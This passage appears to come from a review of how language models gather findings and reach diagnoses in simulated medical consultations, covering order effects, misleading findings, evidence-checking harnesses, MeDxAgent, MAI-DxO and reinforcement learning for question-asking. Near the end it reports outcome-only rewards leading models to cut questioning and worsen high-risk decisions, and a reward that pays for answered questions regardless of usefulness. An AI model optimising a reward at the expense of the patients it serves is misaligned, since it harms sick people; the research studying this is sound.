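In one case from Ling, the order of the findings alone may have changed the model's diagnosis. A 44-year-old woman has had a lump on her shin for a long time, and the reference diagnosis is a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth in the skin. The model had obtained three findings: that shaving irritates the lump, that it doesn't hurt, and where it is. It gave the wrong diagnosis when it was given these findings in the order it had obtained them, and the right one when it was given them in a different order. This could be chance, since the model's answers vary from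 run to run.

### Findings that point the wrong way

Real consultations also turn up findings that suggest the wrong disease. Feng and colleagues invented a strong and a weak version of such a finding for each of 318 MedEVM cases. In one case, a patient has been losing his hearing in one ear for a year because of a ball of fungus in the middle ear. The added finding is an eardrum test that suggests trapped fluid, but the next finding is a tissue sample that shows the fungus, which settles the diagnosis regardless of the eardrum test.

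When the misleading finding came early in the case, eight of the nine models chose the wrong candidate 21.7 to 35.0 percentage points more often with the strong version than with the weak one, and their accuracy was 7.2 to 26.7 points lower. Qwen3-8B lost only 1 point, because it answered so early with either version that the stronger finding could change little. These figures compare two misleading findings, so they don't measure the accuracy lost relative to having no misleading finding.

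A model can reasonably lean towards trapped fluid before the tissue sample arrives, but the sample should remove that suspicion. Yet even after all the findings had arrived, the models gave the wrong candidate 4.4 to 12.5 points more probability with the strong version. When the misleading finding came just after the sufficiency point, the strong version lowered the rate at which the correct diagnosis ranked first by 3.9 to 17.9 points. Three language models had agreed that the original decisive finding still settled each of these cases.

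These probabilities came from conversations in which the model had not yet given a diagnosis, so the misleading finding itself must have kept some of its influence. A model can evidently anchor on a finding as well as on its own diagnosis.

### What a late finding changes

Ling compared the diagnosis before and after each request the model made. Each diagnosis again came from a separate call with no record of earlier diagnoses. The diagnosis was wrong before the request in 630 steps, and in 90.8% of those it was still wrong afterwards.

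In 300 of these steps, the request returned nothing new, and the diagnosis never became correct. In the other 330, the request returned a new fact, but the diagnosis stayed wrong in 272 (82%). Many of the new facts were unimportant, but the diagnosis also stayed wrong in 15 of the 38 steps where the new fact was the one the model ranked highest in Hindsight, when it could see the whole case.

Ling then supplied missing facts in the 114 cases where the diagnosis was wrong after three requests and the model had not found the top-ranked fact. Adding that fact corrected 19 of the diagnoses (16.7%), while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 6 (5.3%). The top-ranked fact therefore helped more often than another fact, but most diagnoses were still wrong after it was added.

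The facts already on the list seem to be part of the reason. The model diagnosed 53 of the 114 cases correctly from the complaint and the top-ranked fact alone. When the same fact came after those from the first three requests, the model got only 18 of the 53 right and missed the other 35 despite having more information. Some of these reversals will be due to chance, because Ling selected the 53 cases for being correct in the first condition. But repeated runs agreed on whether a diagnosis was correct about 89% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

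A later experiment varied both the rank of the added fact and when it arrived, using 33 cases that allowed every combination. Adding the top-ranked fact corrected 38.8 percentage points more of the wrong diagnoses than adding an unrelated fact. The difference was 24.8 points for the second-ranked fact and 10.3 for the third. Timing made little difference. The top-ranked fact corrected 16 of the 33 diagnoses when it arrived after one request and 14 after twelve.

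Both experiments support the conclusion that a decisive fact can correct a diagnosis but often doesn't, though the size of the effect differed. When the top-ranked fact arrived after three requests, it corrected 16.7% of diagnoses in the first experiment and 39.4% in the second, which used fewer cases, chosen by stricter rules.

In the Valley fever case, adding the fact that the man had hiked near Phoenix corrected the diagnosis at all five points where Ling tried it. When Ling instead added a positive laboratory stain for fungus, which the model had ranked third, the model diagnosed a different fungal disease all five times. The stain result was accurate and relevant, but it didn't distinguish Valley fever from the other infection.

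Findings can also shift a model's estimates a lot without bringing it much closer to the correct diagnosis. Ling also asked the model for the probability of each candidate diagnosis. Over the first three steps, the facts from the model's own requests shifted these probabilities almost as much as the Hindsight facts did, but raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by only about 8 points, compared with 30 for the Hindsight facts. The probabilities are rough, since they changed noticeably even when Ling repeated the question with the same evidence.

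### The same findings as dialogue and as summary

Ling's diagnoses came from short lists of facts, so they can't show whether a model overlooks findings in a real dialogue. Johri and colleagues tested this in CRAFT-MD by turning each finished conversation into a paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. This summary condition, which *Hx2Dx* lacks, separates the accuracy lost because findings were never obtained from the accuracy lost because they were presented as dialogue.

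| Model | Answer | Vignette | Summary | Dialogue | Lost to missing findings | Lost to dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | options | 82.0% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 15.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | options | 65.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | options | 63.7% | 51.3% | 42.6% | 12.4 | 8.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | options | 39.5% | 33.5% | 31.9% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | free | 48.6% | 27.2% | 26.4% | 21.4 | 0.8 |
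| GPT-3.5 | free | 37.5% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | free | 22.2% | 5.6% | 6.6% | 16.6 | −1.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | free | 16.9% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.8 | 1.5 |

With answer options, all four models did better with the summary, but for GPT-4 the dialogue accounted for only about a fifth of the loss. Without options, the summary made no significant difference to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse with it. Most of the loss in CRAFT-MD was therefore due to findings that never came up in the conversation, although some of it may reflect how helpfully a vignette presents a case. All four models are old, and newer ones may handle dialogue differently.

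Outside medicine, the form of the conversation can matter much more. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) divided the instructions for tasks such as programming and arithmetic into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user first asks only how long until the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more piece per turn. The model eventually receives everything it needs, whether or not it asks good questions.

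Fifteen models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived in pieces. Accuracy fell even in conversations of only two turns. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution too soon and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it. The models' best conversations were only slightly worse than their best single-turn answers, but results varied far more between conversations than between single-turn answers. In diagnosis, this would mean that a model given the same facts about a patient could be right in one conversation and wrong in another.

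This 25-point drop is much larger than the 4 points that GPT-4 lost to dialogue in CRAFT-MD, probably because the models in CRAFT-MD mostly asked questions until the end, so the transcript contained few wrong answers to build on. Laban and colleagues' models often left several failed attempts in the conversation. If this explanation is right, a model that offers the patient a new guess every few turns should show a larger drop than one that waits until the end to give a diagnosis.

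Later work supports the idea that a model's own replies contribute to the problem. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers removed or shortened the model's earlier turns and found that those turns can carry errors forward.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the comparison with systems that look up documents before answering. These systems were also less accurate and less reliable when a question arrived over several turns. Some did worse when the question was reworded as a series of clues, even without a conversation. Others found the right document but failed to use it in later turns. The size of the loss depends heavily on the system. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn accuracy, and for some methods of looking up documents, merging the conversation into one question recovered the whole loss.

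### Ending without a diagnosis

A model can also use the findings sensibly and still not commit to a disease. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *MedRoundsQA* and labelled the errors by hand, allowing several labels per consultation.

| Error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Hedging, or recommending general tests, although the evidence was sufficient | 40% |
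| Not asking the few questions that mattered | 30% |
| Naming a broad syndrome when the case supported a specific disease | 13% |
| Giving no usable diagnosis | 9% |

So the most common error occurred after the model had the evidence it needed. An example would be answering "a heart or lung problem, further tests needed" after the man with chest pain had mentioned his flight and his heart tests had come back normal.

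The labels overlap and add up to only 92%, so at least 8% of the failures fit none of them, and the figures can't be read as 40% of failures coming from inference and 30% from questioning. It is also easier to judge that the evidence was sufficient when the reviewer knows the answer. Hedging is sometimes appropriate, too. A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient has a clot should say so and order a scan, but *MedRoundsQA* requires a single diagnosis and marks that response wrong.

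In a separate audit, clinicians found repetition in 57% of failed dialogues and anchoring in 49%. In successful dialogues, the model more often took an orderly history (61%) and kept several possible diagnoses in mind as it drew the findings together (48%). These habits involve both asking questions and drawing inferences, and the audit can't show which of them led to the correct diagnosis.

### Checking the evidence before answering

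A system that checks each diagnosis before giving it might prevent both early answers and endless waiting. Feng and colleagues built one, called EVD-Harness, around unmodified language models. It takes these steps whenever a new finding arrives:

1. The system adds the finding to the patient's record and looks up the candidate diagnoses in a reference collection. The collection comes from other published cases and lists the findings that separate similar diseases.
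2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. A separate call to the same model reviews any proposal. It has to explain which findings favour that diagnosis over the alternatives, quote them, and say whether any missing information could change the choice.
4. A program checks that the quotations appear in the patient's record. The system gives the diagnosis only if it passes both the review and this check, and otherwise waits for the next finding.

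On the MedEVM cases, all five models that they tried became more accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | Early answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2% to 85.3% | 11.3% to 10.9% | 59.8% to 8.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.2% to 78.0% | 49.6% to 20.4% | 5.3% to 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9% to 75.6% | 50.2% to 14.9% | 2.7% to 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.9% to 68.4% | 22.3% to 17.8% | 39.3% to 1.3% |
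| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% to 62.9% | 36.0% to 14.4% | 16.4% to 6.0% |

The system also made the models much less sensitive to the order of the findings. Shuffling them changed between 28.5% and 44.5% of outcomes without the system, and between 0.9% and 4.5% with it. However, the figures without the system are not very stable. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases here but only 17.0% in the earlier timing experiment.

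Claude Opus 4.8 made by far the largest gain, 51.1 points, but checking the evidence accounted for less than half of it. Without the system, Claude gave no diagnosis in most cases and was right in about 85% of those it did answer. On a sample of 200 cases, its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when Feng and colleagues showed it only its last two actions and changed how it had to respond, without the reference collection or review. The full system raised accuracy to 86.5%.

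DeepSeek V4 Flash had a similar problem when it could see its own record of waiting. Limiting its view to its last two actions cut the share of cases without an answer from 39.5% to 1.0%. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of the extra answers were probably wrong. Getting a model to answer more often is useful only if it can tell which disease the findings support.

For the other four models, including DeepSeek, the changes to history and format brought no overall gain, and the improvement came from the reference collection and the review. Removing the collection lowered scores by 9.0 to 14.5 points across all five models, and removing the review lowered them by 3.5 to 9.0. The collection therefore contributed more, and it helped with inference by supplying knowledge of which findings separate similar diseases.

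That knowledge should also help when the model has the whole case from the start. Feng and colleagues tested this on two sets of static questions. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, the full system raised accuracy by 3.5 to 8.1 points. On multiple-choice questions from DiagnosisArena, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.1 points. For two of the five models, taking the most common of six direct answers worked better than the full system.

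On DiagnosisArena, every model did better with the reference collection alone than with the full system, which adds a review of the diagnosis. Qwen3.8-27B scored 54.1% unaided, 57.1% with the full system and 64.8% with the reference collection alone. The review protects a model from answering too early in a consultation, but it can also reject a correct diagnosis. This can lower scores on static questions, where the model gets no further findings that might reverse the rejection.

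## Which changes to questioning raise final accuracy

Instead of training a model to ask questions, for example by reinforcement learning, developers can try to improve its consultations by rewriting its instructions or adding calls to the model, as REFINE and the checking system for MedEVM do. Such a change is a useful experiment on questioning if it alters the questions but not the diagnosing step. Most systems change both at once. In *MeDxAgent*, Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026) added their changes one at a time and published the score for each, including the changes that failed.

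### MeDxAgent, one change at a time

The test has 4,421 cases from five sources: 1,489 from MedQA, 988 from published reports in the PubMed database, 897 journal cases from DiagnosisArena, 847 from MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and 200 from CRAFT-MD. The simulated patient answers only from the case text and says "I don't know" if the text has no answer. The model can ask for existing test results but can't order new ones.

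In the baseline system, one GPT-4o call asks the next question, and a separate call reads the dialogue after each reply and lists three candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence score. The consultation ends when a candidate reaches 95% confidence or after 20 turns. A model judge then grades the leading candidate and marks it wrong if it is less specific than the reference diagnosis.

Sanghvi and colleagues built the full system one layer at a time, keeping the best version of each layer before adding the next. In the table, an informative reply is any reply other than "I don't know".

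| System | Accuracy | Questions per case | Informative replies per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.1% | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| Improved prompt | 51.7% | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Improved prompt, always 20 turns | 51.6% | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Improved prompt, separating candidates from turn 2 | 34.7% | 17.4 | 5.5 |
| Improved prompt, separating candidates from turn 5 | 50.4% | 16.1 | 6.3 |
| Improved prompt, separating candidates from turn 10 | 52.8% | 16.0 | 6.4 |
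| The turn-10 system with a search for missing evidence | 50.6% | 19.0 | 8.1 |
| The turn-10 system with a summary | 54.9% | 19.2 | 7.4 |
| Full system | 57.4% | 19.2 | 8.1 |
| Complete case from the start | 66.8% | – | – |

The full system raised accuracy by 10.3 points over the baseline, closing 52% of the gap to the full-information score. Both figures weight the five sources equally, so the 200 CRAFT-MD cases count as much as the 1,489 from MedQA. If every case counts equally, the system closes about 45% of the gap. It helped most with rare diseases, where accuracy rose from 37.1% to 49.0%, and least with common ones, where it rose from 56.3% to 61.1%.

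### What the questions contributed

The improved prompt adds two instructions to the call that asks the questions. The first gives the number of turns remaining and tells the model to start with broad questions and save the most discriminating ones for the end. The second tells it to ask for the patient's age and sex on the first turn. Together they raised accuracy by 4.6 points. The diagnosing call stayed the same and the number of questions hardly changed, so this is good evidence that better questions can on their own improve the diagnosis.

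Much of the gain came from asking for age and sex first. This change alone raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and by 5.5 points on the MedQA cases. The baseline prompt encouraged this question but did not require it. In 39 cases involving children, the baseline assumed the patient was an adult and missed a childhood disease that the new version identified.

The next layer also changes only the questions. From turn 10 on, the questioning call receives the three candidate diagnoses and the reasons for them, and must ask the question that would best distinguish between them. This added 1.1 points. Changes to questioning alone therefore produced 5.7 of the 10.3 points.

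The other 4.6 points came from four additions that also affect inference: a running summary of the dialogue, a panel of ten simulated doctors, a database linking diseases to symptoms, and a search for missing evidence. Only the summary helped when Sanghvi and colleagues added it alone. It raised accuracy by 2.1 points, more than GPT-4 gained from a summary in CRAFT-MD's free-response test. Consultations with the summary were about three questions longer, but the extra questions probably don't explain the gain, because the same system without the summary still scored 52.8% when it used all 20 turns.

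Adding only the panel lowered accuracy to 51.1%, and adding only the database lowered it to 51.7%. Sanghvi and colleagues attribute both drops to overconfidence, which they say ended consultations too soon. Consultations with the panel were slightly shorter, at 15.3 questions instead of 16.0. But those with the database were slightly longer, at 16.5, so stopping too soon can't be the whole explanation for the database's lower accuracy.

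### More informative replies, fewer correct diagnoses

The search for missing evidence is a further call that lists information the model still lacks. Before turn 10, it lists general gaps, such as blood pressure or past illnesses. From turn 10, it also lists findings that would support or exclude each candidate diagnosis. The questioning call then asks about the items on the list.

With the search, informative replies rose from 6.4 to 8.1 per case and the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 60.0% to 57.4%, but accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.6%. Accuracy fell most on MedQA, by 5.4 points, and by less than one point on each of the two sets of published reports.

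The full system also got 8.1 informative replies per case, but its accuracy was 6.8 points higher. The difference must come from which findings the replies contained or how the system used them.

Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the failure to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In their view, the list of gaps steers the questions towards the leading diagnosis, so if that diagnosis is wrong, the model keeps collecting detail about the wrong disease. For example, a model that suspected a strained muscle in the man with chest pain might list recent lifting and tenderness as missing evidence, but omit travel.

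The same search helped within the full system, where removing it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 55.5%. This result supports the explanation because the panel and the database in that system propose a wider range of diseases, so the search can investigate more than one. But the full system also includes the summary, so it is unclear from the scores which component made the search useful. Counting how many questions aimed to confirm the leading diagnosis would have been a more direct test, but Sanghvi and colleagues did not do this.

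### When to start separating the candidates

The same concern applies to questions that separate the leading diagnoses, where timing made a large difference. Accuracy was 52.8% when these questions started at turn 10 and 50.4% when they started at turn 5. Starting at turn 2 lowered accuracy to 34.7%, 12.4 points below the baseline, and it fell on all five sources.

Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors also form hypotheses early, but a doctor has usually heard the complaint by then, so this does not necessarily conflict with their account. A model may have less to work with, as in a consultation that Sanghvi and colleagues print in full. The patient is a 59-year-old prisoner with abdominal pain and jaundice, a yellowing of the skin that often indicates liver or bile duct disease. The first question covered only his age, sex and occupation, and from the reply the model proposed chronic lung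 disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. He mentioned the pain and the jaundice on turn 2. If the model had started separating its candidates right after the first reply, it would have had to choose between three irrelevant diseases before it knew why he had come.

A question that separates the listed candidates helps little if the right disease isn't among them. Expected information gain has the same weakness, because it measures uncertainty only over the listed diagnoses. By turn 10, the list is more likely to include the right disease.

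The collapse at turn 2 may also be due to the instructions used from that point. The version that starts at turn 2 drew "I don't know" in 68.7% of turns, the highest rate of all, and obtained only 5.5 informative replies per case. Its instructions give priority to objective evidence, such as laboratory results, scans and biopsies, which the case text may not contain. They also omit two rules from the ordinary prompt, which are to change the subject after repeated "I don't know" replies and to explore different areas of medicine from time to time. Starting at turn 2 removes both rules for almost the whole consultation.

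The two explanations overlap, since a case file is unlikely to contain results of tests for an irrelevant disease. Researchers could separate them by keeping the instructions identical and varying only whether the model sees its own candidates. Until then, the experiment shows only that this particular prompt is harmful at the start of a consultation, and early anchoring is a plausible reason.

Sanghvi and colleagues also report that, across their fifteen versions, accuracy was higher where "I don't know" replies were rarer, with a correlation of −0.79. Without the turn-2 version, the correlation weakens to about −0.25, so the rate of these replies is a poor predictor of accuracy among the remaining versions.

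Even with the best timing, questions meant to separate the candidate diagnoses raised accuracy by an average of only 1.1 points over the improved prompt alone. On the PubMed cases, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 61.1%. Starting these questions too early can lower accuracy by much more than the best timing raises it.

### Using every turn

Feng and colleagues found large accuracy gains in MedEVM when they stopped models from answering too early. When Sanghvi and colleagues made every consultation last 20 turns, average accuracy was 51.6% instead of 51.7%. They conclude that the 95% confidence rule ends consultations at about the right time.

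The average combines gains on some datasets with losses on others. The extra turns raised accuracy from 63.3% to 66.1% on the PubMed cases and from 22.5% to 24.9% on DiagnosisArena, but lowered it by 1.3 to 2.5 points on the two sets of exam questions and on CRAFT-MD. Published reports probably contain more detail, which leaves more to learn from late questions. The confidence rule may therefore end questioning too early for long case files and later than necessary for short ones.

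An extra turn also helps less here than in MedEVM, where it always reveals another finding. About three quarters of the questions added by this change got the reply "I don't know".

### Smaller gains on other models

Sanghvi and colleagues repeated the main steps with two other models, without changing the prompts. The table again gives averages over the five sources.

| Model | Baseline | Improved prompt | Separating candidates from turn 10 | Full system | Complete case | Share of gap closed |
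|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 66.8% | 52% |
| Grok-4.1 | 51.5% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 65.1% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.6% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 69.3% | 17% |

The prompt that raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.6 points did not improve DeepSeek's. A model that already asks for age and sex early would have little to gain from it. All of DeepSeek's improvement came from separating the candidate diagnoses, and the four later additions did not raise its accuracy further. On the PubMed cases, the full system lowered accuracy relative to the baseline from 69.4% to 63.8% for Grok and from 65.8% to 60.5% for DeepSeek, but raised it from 60.9% to 66.6% for GPT-4o.

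The way Sanghvi and colleagues chose the layers probably explains GPT-4o's larger gain better than their own suggestion that it had more room to improve. They selected each layer by GPT-4o's score on the same cases, so the design suits GPT-4o's particular weaknesses. GPT-4o did start further below its full-information score than DeepSeek, but only by about 2 points, and its gain was more than three times DeepSeek's.

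### When asking beats the complete case

On CRAFT-MD, the full system with GPT-4o scored 66.5% by asking questions, while GPT-4o alone scored 65.5% with the complete case. With Grok, the scores were 62.0% and 60.5%. These differences are two and three patients out of 200, so they could be chance. But a panel and a disease database may also help the system infer more from the same findings than one model reading the case once, so the full-information score isn't a strict upper limit. To measure how much of the gap questioning closed, an evaluator would have to give the complete case to the panel and database as well.

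Some case texts also contain the answer. When the model asked the prisoner about past illnesses on turn 6, he said he had already been diagnosed with both of the conditions that counted as correct, although Sanghvi and colleagues had tried to remove such mentions. The model still ranked a related disease first, and didn't rank either of the two conditions first until turn 17.

In *MEDDxAgent*, a different system despite the similar name, Rose, Hung and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of comparison matters. Their system asks the patient up to five questions, searches the medical literature and ranks the possible diseases, then repeats the cycle up to three times. They tested it on 100 patients with respiratory diseases, 100 with skin diseases and 100 with rare diseases, and it always chose from a fixed list of diseases.

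With GPT-4o and access to the records of similar patients, the system diagnosed 86% of the respiratory cases correctly after 15 questions. GPT-4o scored about 10 points higher, 96% or 97% depending on the prompt, when it had such records and the complete patient profile. Rose and colleagues point out that 86% is 17 points above the 69% that GPT-4o scored from the complete profile, but GPT-4o did not have the records when it scored 69%.

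The first few questions raised accuracy far more than the later ones. When the same diagnosing component had five questions to work from instead of none, its accuracy rose from 27% to 72% on the respiratory cases, from 18% to 40% on the skin cases and from 11% to 50% on the rare diseases. The full system gained much less from asking further questions.

| Cases | 5 questions | 10 questions | 15 questions |
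|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 74% | 78% | 86% |
| Skin | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| Rare diseases | 51% | 56% | 50% |

Each percentage point is one patient, so only the respiratory cases clearly improved. The questions may not account for all of that 12-point gain, because every cycle also repeats the literature search and the ranking.

Rose and colleagues also tried letting the model decide whether to ask, search or diagnose next. This was less accurate than the fixed cycle. The Llama models in particular kept questioning the patient, and many of their questions were redundant.

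### What MAI-DxO can show about questioning

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the best-known system of this kind, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests until it makes a diagnosis. Each test adds its estimated price to the cost of the case, and each visit adds $300.

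A single language model plays five doctors:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities.
- The second picks up to three tests that best separate them.
- The third argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
- The fourth looks for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to reveal much.
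- The fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the five roles agree to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. From the start, the system works from hypotheses, which was very harmful in MeDxAgent. But its opening summary already includes the complaint, and one of the roles is there to challenge the first guess.

On its own, OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel, it reached 79.9% at $2,397. The gain in accuracy was only about four cases, so the main benefit was cutting the cost to less than a third. A more expensive configuration reached 85.5% at $7,184. Nori and colleagues attribute the improvements to the panel, the running cost estimates and combining several model responses. Across models from several companies, accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points.

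*Science* published a study of the system in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on the very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. Physicians without those materials scored 22%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. 박 also cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases as hard as the first set.

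The system's lead over physicians is weak evidence that it asks better questions, because a model that knows more rare diseases would beat a general physician even if both asked the same questions. Comparing the system with the same model working alone is more informative, and the gains in that comparison are smaller. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that accuracy depends strongly on the underlying model and that the system's gains on emergency cases are limited.

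Even that comparison can't isolate the effect of questioning. The panel changes the questions, the choice of tests, the weighing of evidence and the decision to stop all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the 11-point average gain. Exchanging transcripts would help. For example, GPT-4o, which scored 49.3% on these cases when working alone, could diagnose from the panel's questions and results without seeing the debate.

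## Whether training a model to ask also improves its static scores

Training a model to ask questions changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whereas a new prompt does not. The model uses the same weights to ask questions and to diagnose, so this training could also change how it diagnoses from a complete vignette. A model called Doctor-R1 scored much higher on static tests after such training, but the training also rewarded medical accuracy directly, so learning to ask may not have caused the improvement.

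### Learning from simulated consultations

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training then makes the program more likely to repeat the actions that earned more reward.

For a model that interviews patients, the actions are its questions and its final diagnosis. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model interviews the same simulated patient several times. Its choice of words involves chance, so the conversations differ.
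2. A program or a model judge gives each conversation a reward for the final diagnosis, often with further rewards for useful questions.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that patient.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the words in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

Doctor-R1 and the earlier DoctorAgent-RL both learned by a method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization. If conversation $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, and $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation for that patient, the usual measure of how good the conversation was is

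$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

Suppose a model interviews the man with chest pain four times, asking ten questions each time. Two conversations end in the correct diagnosis, an embolism, and get a reward of 1. The other two end in a diagnosis of a strained muscle and get 0. In one of the successful conversations, only the seventh question, about travel, made a difference, but the other nine get the same credit, including one about his diet. In one of the failures, the model may have asked about travel and still diagnosed a strained muscle, in which case the update discourages a good question because of a bad inference.

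Over thousands of cases, questions about diet should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their credit roughly cancels out. But this takes many conversations, and if all four attempts to diagnose a patient fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

### Giving each question its own credit

In *PCQC*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) score each question separately. At a point in the conversation, the model proposes four questions, and the simulated patient answers all of them from the case file. A second model, which doesn't learn, then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis given each answer. If the correct diagnosis is an embolism, and its probability is 70% after a question about travel but 30% after each of the other three, the mean is 40% and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the travel question gets a credit of +1.5 and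 the others get −0.5 each. The conversation continues with only one of the four questions, but the first model learns from all of them.

When trained with four full conversations per patient, a model rewarded only for its final diagnosis averaged 49.4% accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice cases. Adding credit for the question the model asked raised this to 54.2%, and extending the credit to the questions it didn't ask raised it to 59.6%. The first two figures come from single training runs, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. More conversations can partly make up for the lack of credit for questions. With 32 per patient, the model rewarded only for its final diagnosis reached about 56%.

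Other methods assign credit differently. *ProMed* (2025) scores the information from each question with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *ATPO* (2026) lets a conversation branch and compares the branches. In tests by Li, Wan and colleagues, this method was about as accurate as training on the final reward alone but needed half as many questions.

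Across all four test sets, the model's average accuracy rose from 49.5% before reinforcement learning to 63.1% afterwards, while the average number of questions it asked barely changed, from 1.46 to 1.51. It must therefore have asked better questions or drawn better conclusions. These results don't show which, because the training rewards both. The training cases also come largely from the same exam collections as the tests.

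A further experiment measured the effect of the question separately. For each of 128 MedQA cases, the trained model proposed four opening questions and then finished the consultation eight times from each. It reached the correct diagnosis in 65.1% of attempts when it started from the question that the second model rated highest, against 60.9% when it started from a question picked at random. The same model finished every consultation, so the 4.2-point difference comes from the opening question and the patient's answer. No interviewer could choose questions this way, because the rating uses the patient's reply and the correct diagnosis, but the result shows that a better question can improve the diagnosis without any change in the model's inference.

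### What a reward for outcomes does to questioning

Rewards can also teach a model to ask fewer questions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, on artificial cases in which every finding is either present or absent. They wrote the rules that generate the cases, so they could calculate the best strategy exactly. The model earns a score for its final action and loses 0.03 for each question it asks.

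One version of the training used only this reward. Another, called dense because it rewards steps along the way, also gave each question credit for reducing the entropy of the patient's hidden risk level. A third version trained asking and deciding separately. The table shows the results for patients with chest or abdominal pain, scored without the extra credit. An attempt counts as near-optimal if it comes within 0.03 of the best strategy's score, and the model had twelve attempts at each case.

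| Training | Questions per case | Average score | Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 26% |
| Outcome only | 1.8 | 0.285 | 38% |
| Outcome and information | 2.1 | 0.313 | 67% |
| Asking and deciding separately | 5.0 | 0.304 | 74% |
| Best strategy | 3.9 | – | – |

Rewarding the model only for outcomes mainly changed when it stopped asking questions. This raised the average score even though the model, which had already been asking too few questions, now asked fewer. It could also lead to worse decisions for the sickest patients. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital. The best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment. Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so this case can only illustrate the risk.

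When the model was also rewarded for gaining information, it asked only slightly more questions than with the outcome reward alone, so most of the improvement must come from which questions it asked or what it decided afterwards. Murphy and Saenz favour the choice of questions as the explanation, but their comparison doesn't separate the two.

More questioning didn't always help, either. In a second task, the model had to choose a dose of a blood thinner. It asked an average of 1.4 questions when trained on the outcome reward alone, and 2.7 when it also received moderate credit for information, close to the ideal of about 2.8. But its average score fell slightly, from −0.012 to −0.036. In this task, even perfect questioning gains little over always choosing the same action.

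In a third task, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, training started from a model that had already learned careful questioning from examples. Outcome-based training cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per case and raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but its score on the seven high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032. Giving the model credit for information did not prevent this. This task and the previous one had only one training run per method.

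### DoctorAgent-RL

*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, a model built from Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first trained it to imitate 1,000 consultations, then trained it in conversations with simulated patients. They set a random turn limit for each of these conversations so that the model would learn to adapt to the number of turns available. The limit ranged from two to ten turns, according to *TrustMed-RL* (2026).

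Its reward has three parts. The diagnosis and the recommended treatment earn up to 5 points each, depending on how many words they share with the reference. A question earns 1 point if the patient answers it and loses 2 points if the patient refuses. The third part penalises breaches of the consultation rules. Nine answered questions therefore earn 9 points, almost as many as the 10 for a perfect diagnosis and treatment, even if none of the questions helps to tell one disease from another.

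DoctorAgent-RL averaged 53.9% for diagnosis and treatment advice on 2,082 test cases, the highest of the models compared. Removing reinforcement learning lowered its score by 6.5%, even though that version used the most turns. The version without the initial imitation training scored 5.5% lower than the full model and used the fewest turns. Imitation seems to have taught the model to keep asking questions, while reinforcement learning seems to have improved its questions or conclusions. Training with a random turn limit added only 1.2% under matched conditions, but a model trained with a fixed limit kept to that limit even when the instructions changed.

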